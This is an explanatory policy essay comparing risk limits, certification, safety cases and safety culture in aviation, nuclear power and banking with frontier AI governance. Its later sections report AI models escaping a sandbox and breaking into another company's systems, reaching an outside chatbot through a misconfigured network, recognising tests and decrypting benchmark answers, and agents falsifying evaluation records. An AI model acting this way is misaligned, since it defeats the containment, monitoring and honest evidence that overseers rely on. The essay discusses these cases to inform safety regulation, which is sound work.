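Critics say the principle is vague and leads to excessive caution. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the US version for radiation, which requires exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping its maximum doses, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). Plants would instead have to take specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the maximum. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removed ambiguity without lowering standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of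 Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still below the maximum.

A large advantage of ALARP for AI is that a regulator can apply it without a precise estimate of the total risk. A regulator could ask why a company hadn't adopted a filter for questions about biological weapons when its competitors already ran one at modest cost. The answer would depend on what the filter costs and roughly how much it helps. But a regulator can't use ALARP to decide when a model is too dangerous to release even with every affordable safeguard, so it also needs an upper limit on risk.

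### The worst year in a thousand for a bank

Bank regulators limit the chance that a bank will run out of capital, the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international rules. Its formula, given in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), is meant to ensure that a bank has enough capital to absorb a year's loan losses with 99.9 percent confidence, so losses should exceed capital about once in a thousand years. Banks that meet certain conditions may use their own measures of credit risk, such as the probability that a borrower will default, as the main inputs. Regulators set the confidence level and the correlation between borrowers, meaning how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble together.

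The correlation matters a great deal. If p is the probability that an average borrower defaults, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of borrowers who default in the one-in-a-thousand year is:

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)]

For company loans with a 1 percent chance of default, the rules set the correlation at about 0.19, which gives a default rate of about 14 percent in the bad year. A correlation of 0.30 would give 22 percent. Both results use the same 99.9 percent confidence level, so the accuracy of that figure depends on the regulators' assumption about correlation. The formula also covers only losses on loans. Silicon Valley Bank failed because it lost money on bonds when interest rates rose, and its depositors then rushed to withdraw their savings.

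Much of the difference between aviation's one in a billion, the NRC's one in 10,000 and the banks' one in a thousand comes from the units. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, would suffer one about every 3,300 years. The equivalent figure is 10,000 years for a reactor at the benchmark and 1,000 for a bank. The three are within a factor of ten of each other, although the failures are very different. An AI threshold would be meaningless until somebody had decided whether it applied to a single request, a model, a company or the whole industry, and over what period.

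### Capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could base these thresholds on estimates of risk, what a model can do, or other factors. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in the companies' safety frameworks.

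OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, for example by helping someone create one as severe as the most dangerous biological agents, which could kill millions. OpenAI chooses in advance which test scores indicate that a model may have reached a level. Under Anthropic's policy from the same year, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

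OpenAI defines severe harm, its equivalent of aviation's "catastrophic", as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its framework has no equivalent of aviation's "extremely improbable", because it attaches no probability to any specific danger. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 0 percent for stating its risk tolerance in numbers.

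Companies have a good reason to leave out the probability of harm. They can already test whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus, but the chance that someone will use those instructions to kill people also depends on how many people want to, how competent they are and how well hospitals and police would respond. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. There are also few past incidents to learn from. The computing power used for training is even easier to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer attention. Koessler and colleagues consider it a reasonable first filter but too poor a guide to risk to decide whether a model can be released.

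The rule of three is easier to apply to AI than to aircraft, because a computer can run a million test prompts far more quickly than an airline can fly a million hours. Three million prompts without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model breaks a rule less than once in a million prompts. This holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones. They may roughly match those of ordinary customers asking for medical advice, but not those of attackers, who adapt. A measured rate can therefore support a numerical limit on everyday errors much better than a limit on deliberate misuse.

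Because nobody has calculated the risk at each capability threshold, a company may be far stricter about one danger than another without knowing it. Its threshold for cyberattacks might allow a hundred times as much expected harm as its threshold for biological weapons. A threshold can also go out of date even if the model stays the same, for example when criminals become better organized or hospitals improve their defenses.

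### Putting a probability on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example how much a model may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. Analysts would then map the steps from a model's abilities to that harm, starting with a few important scenarios because a complete map isn't feasible. Finally, they would work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Company staff would still run day-to-day capability tests, but each threshold would have an explicit reason.

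An example with invented numbers shows both the appeal and the difficulty of a numerical limit. Suppose the limit is a one in 1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack that wouldn't have happened without the model. Analysts guess that ten groups a year will try to get help with such an attack, that one in 100 will get past the safeguards, and that one in 1,000 of those will succeed because of the model's help. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 10,000 a year, which is well within the limit. But it would not be unusual for any of the three guesses to be wrong by a factor of three. If all three are too low by that much, the risk is 2.7 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit. If all three are too high by that much, the risk is below one in 250,000.

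A figure such as "one in 10,000" is falsely precise when it rests on guesses. It looks like a measurement, and people who didn't see the guesses may treat it as one. A company that needs a figure below the limit may also be tempted to adjust a guess that nobody can disprove. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different steps in an attack without judging the total. Both would help with bias but wouldn't supply the missing data. The researchers therefore recommend that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or run more tests.

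The case for a limit is that companies will otherwise decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing the results. A company that has spent heavily on a model and then finds a problem has a strong incentive to conclude that the problem is tolerable. Capability thresholds announced in advance provide some of the same protection, but only if the company doesn't loosen them when a model gets close.

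Choosing a tolerable level of risk would be difficult even with perfect data. Regulators often borrow figures from each other, and many have settled on a one in a million yearly risk of death for an individual. They agree much less about disasters, so there is no single standard to copy. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people varied from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

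AI also raises the problem of choosing a baseline. Cyberattacks happened before AI, which is one reason to hold a company responsible only for the increase its model causes. But if a competitor has already released a similar model, that increase may be close to zero, and every company can use the same excuse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A limit on the combined risk from all frontier models would remove this excuse, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among the companies, as the British regulators divided theirs among Concorde's hundred imagined failures.

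### Who should set the limit

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's comparison for the Centre for Future Generations, found that governments commonly define how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, and weigh it against the benefits. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check. But AI companies mostly govern themselves. Özcan describes them as watching for "a loosely defined state or condition" that may lead to an equally loose response.

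Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. The strongest reason is that the choice is largely about values. It involves deciding how many lives a scientific advance is worth and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Engineers have no special authority on either question, and the people who would die in an attack may never have used the company's products. A company can still experiment with its own thresholds, which would at least show how much risk it already accepts without saying so.

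The government can choose a limit even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is, though the disagreement makes the limit hard to enforce. Someone who puts the yearly risk of a disaster at one in 100 and someone who puts it at one in a million could agree that society should accept no more than one in 10,000. They would then argue about whether a particular model meets the limit, which is more useful because evidence can change the answer.

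The older industries also show ways to divide the work between regulators and companies. Under the Basel rules, regulators choose the confidence level and banks supply many of the inputs. The NRC's new licensing rule for reactors, known as Part 53, gives companies more say. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). The NRC must find the measures acceptable, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. A rule like Part 53 would suit AI's pace, because a company could propose a new measure when the old one stopped making sense. But a new AI agency would have almost nothing comparable to the decades of reactor analysis the NRC can use to judge proposals, so in the early years companies would in effect set their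 own limits.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies have already taken over the decision about how much risk is tolerable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that early risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems, established thresholds that society accepted. AI has no equivalent, and in their view companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with tolerances shaped by a supposed arms race and by speculation about human extinction. They also argue that these groups have replaced established safety terms with vaguer ones. They are most concerned about military AI, where they fear weak thresholds will allow unreliable systems to be used in life-and-death decisions.

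The complaint about language is fair, since OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds" in 2023 although they contained no probability of harm. Someone who knew the phrase from nuclear engineering would have assumed a much stronger promise. But the contrast with nuclear power is less sharp than Khlaaf and West suggest, because the NRC never made one in 10,000 a legal definition of adequate protection and deliberately leaves the boundaries around it imprecise. The more important difference is that a public agency chose the number and engineers have an accepted, if imperfect, way to calculate whether a plant meets it. Congress could copy the number into an AI law next year, but the method of calculation wouldn't carry over to AI. Khlaaf and West's case is strongest for uses such as identifying targets, where testers can count errors and a numerical limit would be practical now.

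Aviation has a precedent for regulating dangers that nobody can calculate. The FAA couldn't work out a probability of failure for some emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much. It exempted that equipment from the usual probability rule and required particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could similarly set numerical limits for errors that testers can count and require safeguards against misuse or loss of control. It would then have to explain why it chose those safeguards and how it would know if they were no longer enough.

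## Showing that a system is within the limit

A limit on risk is of little use until somebody can show that a particular product meets it. In aviation and nuclear power, the company has to produce the evidence before an airliner carries passengers or a reactor starts up. Banks can't stop trading while an agency studies them, so they have to keep showing that they would survive a crisis.

### Aircraft type certification

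A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The two sides agree which rules the design must meet. Most come from a standing code, and the FAA writes "special conditions" for features that the code doesn't cover. They then agree how the company will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation, inspection, laboratory test or test flight. The company does the work, and the FAA, or company staff acting on the FAA's behalf, checks the results. The factory needs a separate approval, and each aircraft it builds needs its own to confirm that the aircraft matches the certified design.

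In one severe test, a wing has to hold for three seconds under one and a half times the heaviest load that engineers expect in service. When Airbus tried this with the A380 in 2006, the wing broke just short of the target and the company had to strengthen it. Software can't be tested this way, so certifiers look at how the company wrote it. For the most critical programs, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements and test that it meets each one.

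Certification is good at catching a design that falls short of its specification, but it can miss a danger when the company and the agency share a wrong assumption. Boeing's 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, for which the FAA wrote special conditions, and Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed within ten days in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. At the calculated rate, the chance of even one such failure by then was about one in 100. Boeing had wrongly concluded from its tests that a short circuit in one cell wouldn't spread to the next.

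A type certificate covers a fixed design. Manufacturers can make minor changes through a simplified procedure, but the FAA has to approve any change that appreciably affects matters such as weight, strength or reliability. After a significant change, the affected parts normally have to meet current rules instead of those in force when the design was new. There are exceptions, and the 737 MAX entered service under an amendment to a certificate from 1967. If someone discovers a danger later, the FAA can order every owner to inspect, repair or ground the aircraft.

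### Nuclear licensing

Reactor designers rely on defense in depth, the use of several independent safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes and a thick concrete building encloses the vessel. To get a license, a company has to show that its plant would survive a set list of accidents, including a complete break in the largest cooling pipe, even if a safety component also fails. This analysis shows whether the plant would survive each accident on the list, but not how likely the accident is or what happens when three small failures happen together.

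Probabilistic risk assessment fills that gap. Analysts start with a mishap, ask what else would have to fail before the fuel overheated, and multiply the probabilities. Take a plant, with invented numbers, that loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the fuel until its control batteries run down. The pump fails one time in 20. If it works, the crew has a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the batteries die. An event tree sets out the possible paths:

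| After the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.05 × 0.9996 | About 1 in 20 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both generators fail, the pump runs, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.9 | About 1 in 58,000 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both generators fail, the pump runs, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 | About 1 in 526,000 | Core damage |
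| Both generators fail and so does the pump | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Core damage |

The two bad paths add up to about one in 345,000 per year. Analysts would draw similar trees for pipe breaks, fires and other mishaps, and compare the total with the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000.

The 0.0004 chance that both generators fail is 1/50 times 1/50, which assumes that they fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a common-cause failure, in which something such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel stops both at once. The chance of core damage rises to about one in 100,000, more than three times as high, although each generator is only slightly less reliable.

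Analysts have used the method to find risks that the fixed list of accidents didn't reveal. The first full study, which the NRC published in 1975, concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

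But an event tree contains only the events somebody thought to include. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) points out that engineers chose the height of Fukushima's seawall and the position of its emergency generators before construction began, and that both choices made the accident worse. An event tree that left out a tsunami higher than the wall would have counted those generators as separate safeguards.

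American nuclear plants assess later changes with a set of written questions. These include whether the change would make an accident more than minimally more likely or its consequences more than minimally worse, and whether it could create a type of accident that the original analysis didn't cover. If every answer is no and the change doesn't alter the license itself, the operator can go ahead, keeping a record for inspectors. Otherwise it needs the NRC's approval first.

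### Stress tests and model validation

Each year the Federal Reserve calculates how a hypothetical recession would affect the largest banks. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks in the test would have lost more than $550 billion, and their main measure of capital would have fallen from 13.4 to 11.6 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, compared with a minimum of 4.5 percent. A bank that does badly in the test has to hold more capital.

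A stress test can show that a bank is fragile without anyone knowing how likely the recession it simulates is. But regulators learn little from it about a crisis they didn't imagine. Silicon Valley Bank, which rising interest rates helped bring down, had grown so quickly that it wasn't due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024, the year after it failed. The 2022 scenario wouldn't have helped much anyway, because it assumed interest rates would stay low.

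Banks also use thousands of models of their own, to price loans or to estimate how much a trading desk could lose. Guidance that two federal regulators issued in 2011 asked banks to have a model's logic, data and record checked by people who hadn't built it. For example, if a model predicts that a desk will lose more than $10 million on only one day in 100, the record should show two or three such losses in a year of 250 trading days. Ten would be strong evidence that the model is wrong.

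Validators can approve a bad model. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase gave its London investment office a new risk model, which the bank's own review group had approved, and the office's reported risk fell by about half. A spreadsheet used for the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. The office later lost more than $6 billion.

Financial regulation handles change better than aviation or nuclear regulation because regulators repeat the stress test every year and expect the bank to have changed since the last one. The method would also suit AI companies. A regulator could tell a company to assume that criminals have stolen an engineer's password, or that ten times as many people as expected are asking for help with a weapon, and then see which safeguards still work.

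### The parts of a safety case

A company that follows every design rule may still have a dangerous product if the rules have a gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that people in energy, petrochemicals and transport learned this from accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Their alternative was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system counts as unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe.

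A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the company wants to show, and the argument is the reasoning that leads to it. The evidence supports each step of the argument, and the context sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues call the claim an "objective" and the context the "scope". They sketched a case for a model of the time that was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if somebody wanted it to. The table shows their case beside an invented one for a more dangerous model.

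| Part | Sketch by Buhl and colleagues | Invented case for a model that could help build a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in 10 million per year | Release adds less than the permitted amount to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack |
| Argument | The model stays below a set of red lines, and a model below them can't cause such an event | Filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, staff catch persistent attackers, and thieves can't copy the model |
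| Evidence | Expert advice on the red lines, ability tests, attacks by outside testers, forecasts of later improvement | Attacks by outside testers, records of banned accounts, a security audit, police estimates of how many people would try |
| Context | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff | Customers can use the model only on the company's computers, with all filters running |

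The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues don't say that it would be good enough for a real model. Its weak point is that nothing in the evidence could establish a probability as low as one in 10 million. The experts who draw the red lines have to say how a test score translates into a number of deaths, and they would mostly be guessing. The best argument for writing safety cases is that they show this guess, which a company's usual list of test scores leaves out.

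*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identifies four kinds of argument that a company could make. The company could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the company might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy.

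The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest of these to support, but it stops holding as models improve. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra, then its next model, might reach "Critical", the company's highest level of ability, for cyberattacks. A safety case for a model with that level of ability has to rest on controls or trustworthiness, which are much harder to test than whether a model can answer a question about viruses.

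The closest thing to a finished safety case of this kind is Anthropic's October 2025 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without somebody noticing. It judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Neither report put a number on the risk, so a regulator with a numerical limit couldn't have used them to decide whether the models met it.

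Safety cases can also be seriously flawed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The methods for AI are newer, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about them "nascent".

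### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

The safety argument for an AI model has to start before release, because the model can do damage while its developer is still training it. A test flight similarly endangers the aircraft's crew and anyone below. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

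In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of ability.

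OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out a formal sequence of safety reviews. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and then to release. Before each move, a review has to cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI's main safeguard changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet count on a model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend. Isolation can't do much once employees use the model for real work, because they give it access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. So before they use it, the model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can spot bad behavior. OpenAI tests the model further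 before release, with outsiders also testing the most capable models, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards.

This resembles nuclear licensing more than aircraft certification, since OpenAI explicitly uses defense in depth and asks what happens when one layer fails. An early failure came on September 20, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then added two more barriers and built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

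The largest difference from both older industries is who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Boeing, by contrast, needs the FAA's approval. OpenAI did drop the release of a new model that September, as Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, but outsiders can't tell how bad the evidence has to be before the company decides against a release.

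### The missing specification

Every method so far compares a product with a description of what it should do. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue in *When Code Isn't Law* that deep learning, the technique behind all frontier models, prevents this comparison. An aircraft's designers decide what each part is for, so an inspector can compare the part with the drawing. Training sets a model's billions of internal numbers automatically, without anyone deciding what each one is for. The developers can read every number and still not know what the model will do with a new request. Judge and colleagues conclude that nobody can directly analyze such a system, specify it or audit it against a regulation.

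More tests alone would not solve this problem. An engineer who has seen a wing survive one and a half times its maximum load can use physics to infer that it will survive smaller loads. A model that refuses a million dangerous requests may still answer the next one if the user writes it in verse or in Zulu. Without a theory of how the model works, testers have only statistics to generalize from the cases they tried, and statistics help only when the untried cases are similar.

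Judge and colleagues want to keep the kind of expert agency that served aviation and nuclear power. They want governments to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into designs that people could prove safe. Their regime would probably need a single authority, licenses, disclosure of training data and methods, and the ability to intervene quickly. It would also need formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system will always behave in a certain way.

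The first half of this proposal is practical now, and most of it doesn't depend on understanding the inside of a model. The second half needs an exact statement of what the system must never do. A mathematician can prove that a program never writes outside a certain area of memory because that statement is exact, but no one has an exact statement of "never helps a terrorist". A chemistry lesson may or may not violate that rule, depending on who is listening. A transparent kind of AI would therefore still lack a specification for some of the most important dangers, although it would be far easier to inspect for the others.

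### Models that recognize tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. Researchers in West Virginia had helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models have learned to recognize tests without anyone setting out to teach them.

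When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found no flagrant misbehavior in early testing. But the model had often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A month later, Anthropic described two cases in which the same model got stuck on a hard search question, guessed that the question came from a published test, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answers.

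Models can also interfere with the evidence. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's article for the advocacy group Committee for Justice, describes a safety test in which OpenAI told tens of thousands of AI agents to work alone. Some found each other, organized against the evaluator and learned to falsify parts of the record. A regulator that certified a model from its test logs could therefore be relying on falsified evidence.

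Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. By the rule of three, if a model completes 3,000 tests without a bad action, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 situations of that kind. But if the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. Testers can then support a limit of only one in 100. They usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognized, because it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

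The obvious remedy is to measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, just as measuring emissions on the road caught Volkswagen. OpenAI replays records of real coding work by its employees to see how a new model would behave, 日本時事新聞 reports, and it monitors all staff use of models that can operate tools. These replays are hard to distinguish from real work, but they contain few chances to do something terrible, and adding one makes the scene look staged again. A model's ability to recognise tests does less harm to tests of ability, where the main worry is that the model deliberately does badly, than to tests of how it chooses to behave. This is a difficulty for safety cases, which are having to move from evidence about ability to evidence about behaviour.

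### What a regulator could still certify

Some people conclude that regulators should not require approval before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can fully specify in advance the conditions in which an AI system will operate, so the law should hold the system accountable for what it does. Depp thinks that no finite set of tests can certify a changing system, and prefers continuous checks to a license.

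No test can prove a general-purpose model safe for every use. But aviation has long licensed pilots, whose behavior nobody can fully specify either. An examiner can't read a pilot's brain, and the pilot knows it's an exam. The license is still useful because it screens out people who can't fly, airlines keep retesting their pilots, and recorders on the aircraft show how they fly on ordinary flights. A license for an AI model could likewise set a minimum standard, expire, and be backed up by monitoring. It would support weaker conclusions than a pilot's license does, since examiners have a century of experience with how human beings go wrong. A bad model can also have millions of users, far more people than a bad pilot can carry at a time.

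Certification in the stricter sense works best for the equipment around a model. An inspector can check specifications such as "no data leaves this network" and "every copy stops within 35 seconds", and it is clear when a company has failed to meet them. The leak on September 20 came from the sort of configuration error that an inspector could look for. Certification can also work for AI with a narrow job. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the FAA's existing powers generally allow it to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, where somebody can write down what the system is supposed to do. Certification may be harder in nuclear plants, because Verma and Williams expect that traditional safety cases will have difficulty providing the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require.

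Control of changes needs the most redesign. An aircraft maker can usually say which parts a new seat affects, but a small amount of extra training can change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to that training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues would require a new safety case after a further 10 percent of the original training computation, which is far more than Betley's experiment used, or after about a year's worth of improvements to prompts and tools.

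Companies have begun to write their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models that the company has released and to some that only its staff use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework requires an update if a model's abilities change materially or if a new connection to other software raises the risk. The nuclear industry's questions would make a tougher rule because they also cover whether a change could create a new kind of accident. Any retraining of a model could do so, so the company would have to repeat at least its basic safety tests every time. Computers can run most of those tests overnight, so this would be a much lighter burden for an AI company than for Boeing.

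## Building the cultural layer inside companies

A company can run safety tests every night and still gain little if the engineer who notices a strange result doesn't want to be the one who delays the launch. Nuclear experts took up this problem after the Chernobyl disaster and called what was missing there "safety culture", a term that has since spread to most dangerous industries.

### The reports after Chernobyl

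The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but didn't define it. The panel's 1991 report, *Safety Culture*, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves as "an overriding priority".

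The panel gave managers most of the work. It said they should state in writing that safety comes before production and schedules, and give staff enough time and money to work without rushing. An internal unit should check safety practices and report to senior management, and bonuses shouldn't depend on output alone. Staff should ask themselves before a task whether they understand it and what could go wrong, follow procedures even when a quicker way exists, and stop and think when something unexpected happens.

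INSAG expected every company to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it suggested evidence to look for, such as what managers tell staff who worry that a safety problem is delaying a reactor's restart.

In 1986 the panel mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators, who broke several rules. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), it put more of the blame on the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. Engineers had measured this effect in 1983, but the designers didn't fix it and the crew didn't know how dangerous it was. The panel still thought poor safety culture had contributed, but now attributed that culture to the designers and regulators as well as the control room staff. An investigation at an AI company could repeat the panel's 1986 mistake if it looked no further than the employee who misconfigured a network.

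### Working practices

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a problem with the landing gear until the aircraft ran out of fuel. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but nobody insisted, and ten people died. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge the captain and captains to listen. The US Navy's version covers decision making, adaptability, situational awareness, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Naval aviators take classroom training every year, and an instructor assesses their teamwork in a real or simulated flight. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its hydraulics over Iowa. The crew and an off-duty instructor worked out how to steer with the engines, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived, which the captain credited to the training.

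In a just culture, a company doesn't punish people for honest mistakes that they report, but it does punish recklessness. Aviation's confidential reporting systems depend on this distinction, since few people will report themselves to someone who may fire them. INSAG likewise wanted managers to learn from errors and to discipline gross negligence without encouraging people to hide mistakes. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. An AI engineer's colleague would probably also have exposed a test system to the internet if the setup guide was wrong, but probably wouldn't have switched off the monitoring to finish early. The hard case is a team in which everyone switches off the monitoring because it gives so many false alarms, since firing one engineer wouldn't fix the alarms.

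Authority to stop work means that anyone who sees a danger can halt the job without asking a manager. Reactor operators have this power, and so do workers at many oil companies. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, but when a pressure test of the well gave abnormal results, the crew found an explanation for them and carried on. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

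Banks divide the control of risk into three lines of defense. The first line is the traders and lenders, who take the risks and have to keep within limits. The second is the risk and compliance staff who set those limits. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on how well the first two are working. How well the arrangement works depends heavily on which staff have status. In 2004 Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned the board that the bank's sales culture was outrunning its controls. HBOS dismissed him later that year. KPMG, the bank's auditor, reviewed and rejected his complaints, but in 2008 HBOS needed a government rescue. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given British banks a false sense of security, partly because the staff who brought in revenue dominated the staff who checked them.

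### Evidence that the practices work

Researchers have studied crew resource management in far more detail than the other practices. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. It is much harder to show that the training reduces crashes. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 evaluations, described the training's true impact as still undetermined.

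*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found that US Navy aviators liked and understood the training, but that the rate of serious accidents did not change significantly between 1997 and 2007. Failures of crew resource management contributed to 69 percent of the 238 accidents in the study, compared with 56 percent in an earlier study of 1990 to 1996. The Navy had introduced the training in the late 1980s, though, so much of any benefit could already have been present in 1997. It updated the curriculum in 1999, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the Navy would have had more accidents without the training.

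The best evidence of lives saved comes from surgery. The US Veterans Health Administration adapted the aviation course for its operating rooms. Surgical teams spent a day learning to challenge each other, then used a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, by Neily, Mills and colleagues, compared 74 hospitals that had taken the course with 34 that hadn't yet, using records of 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and by 7 percent in the others.

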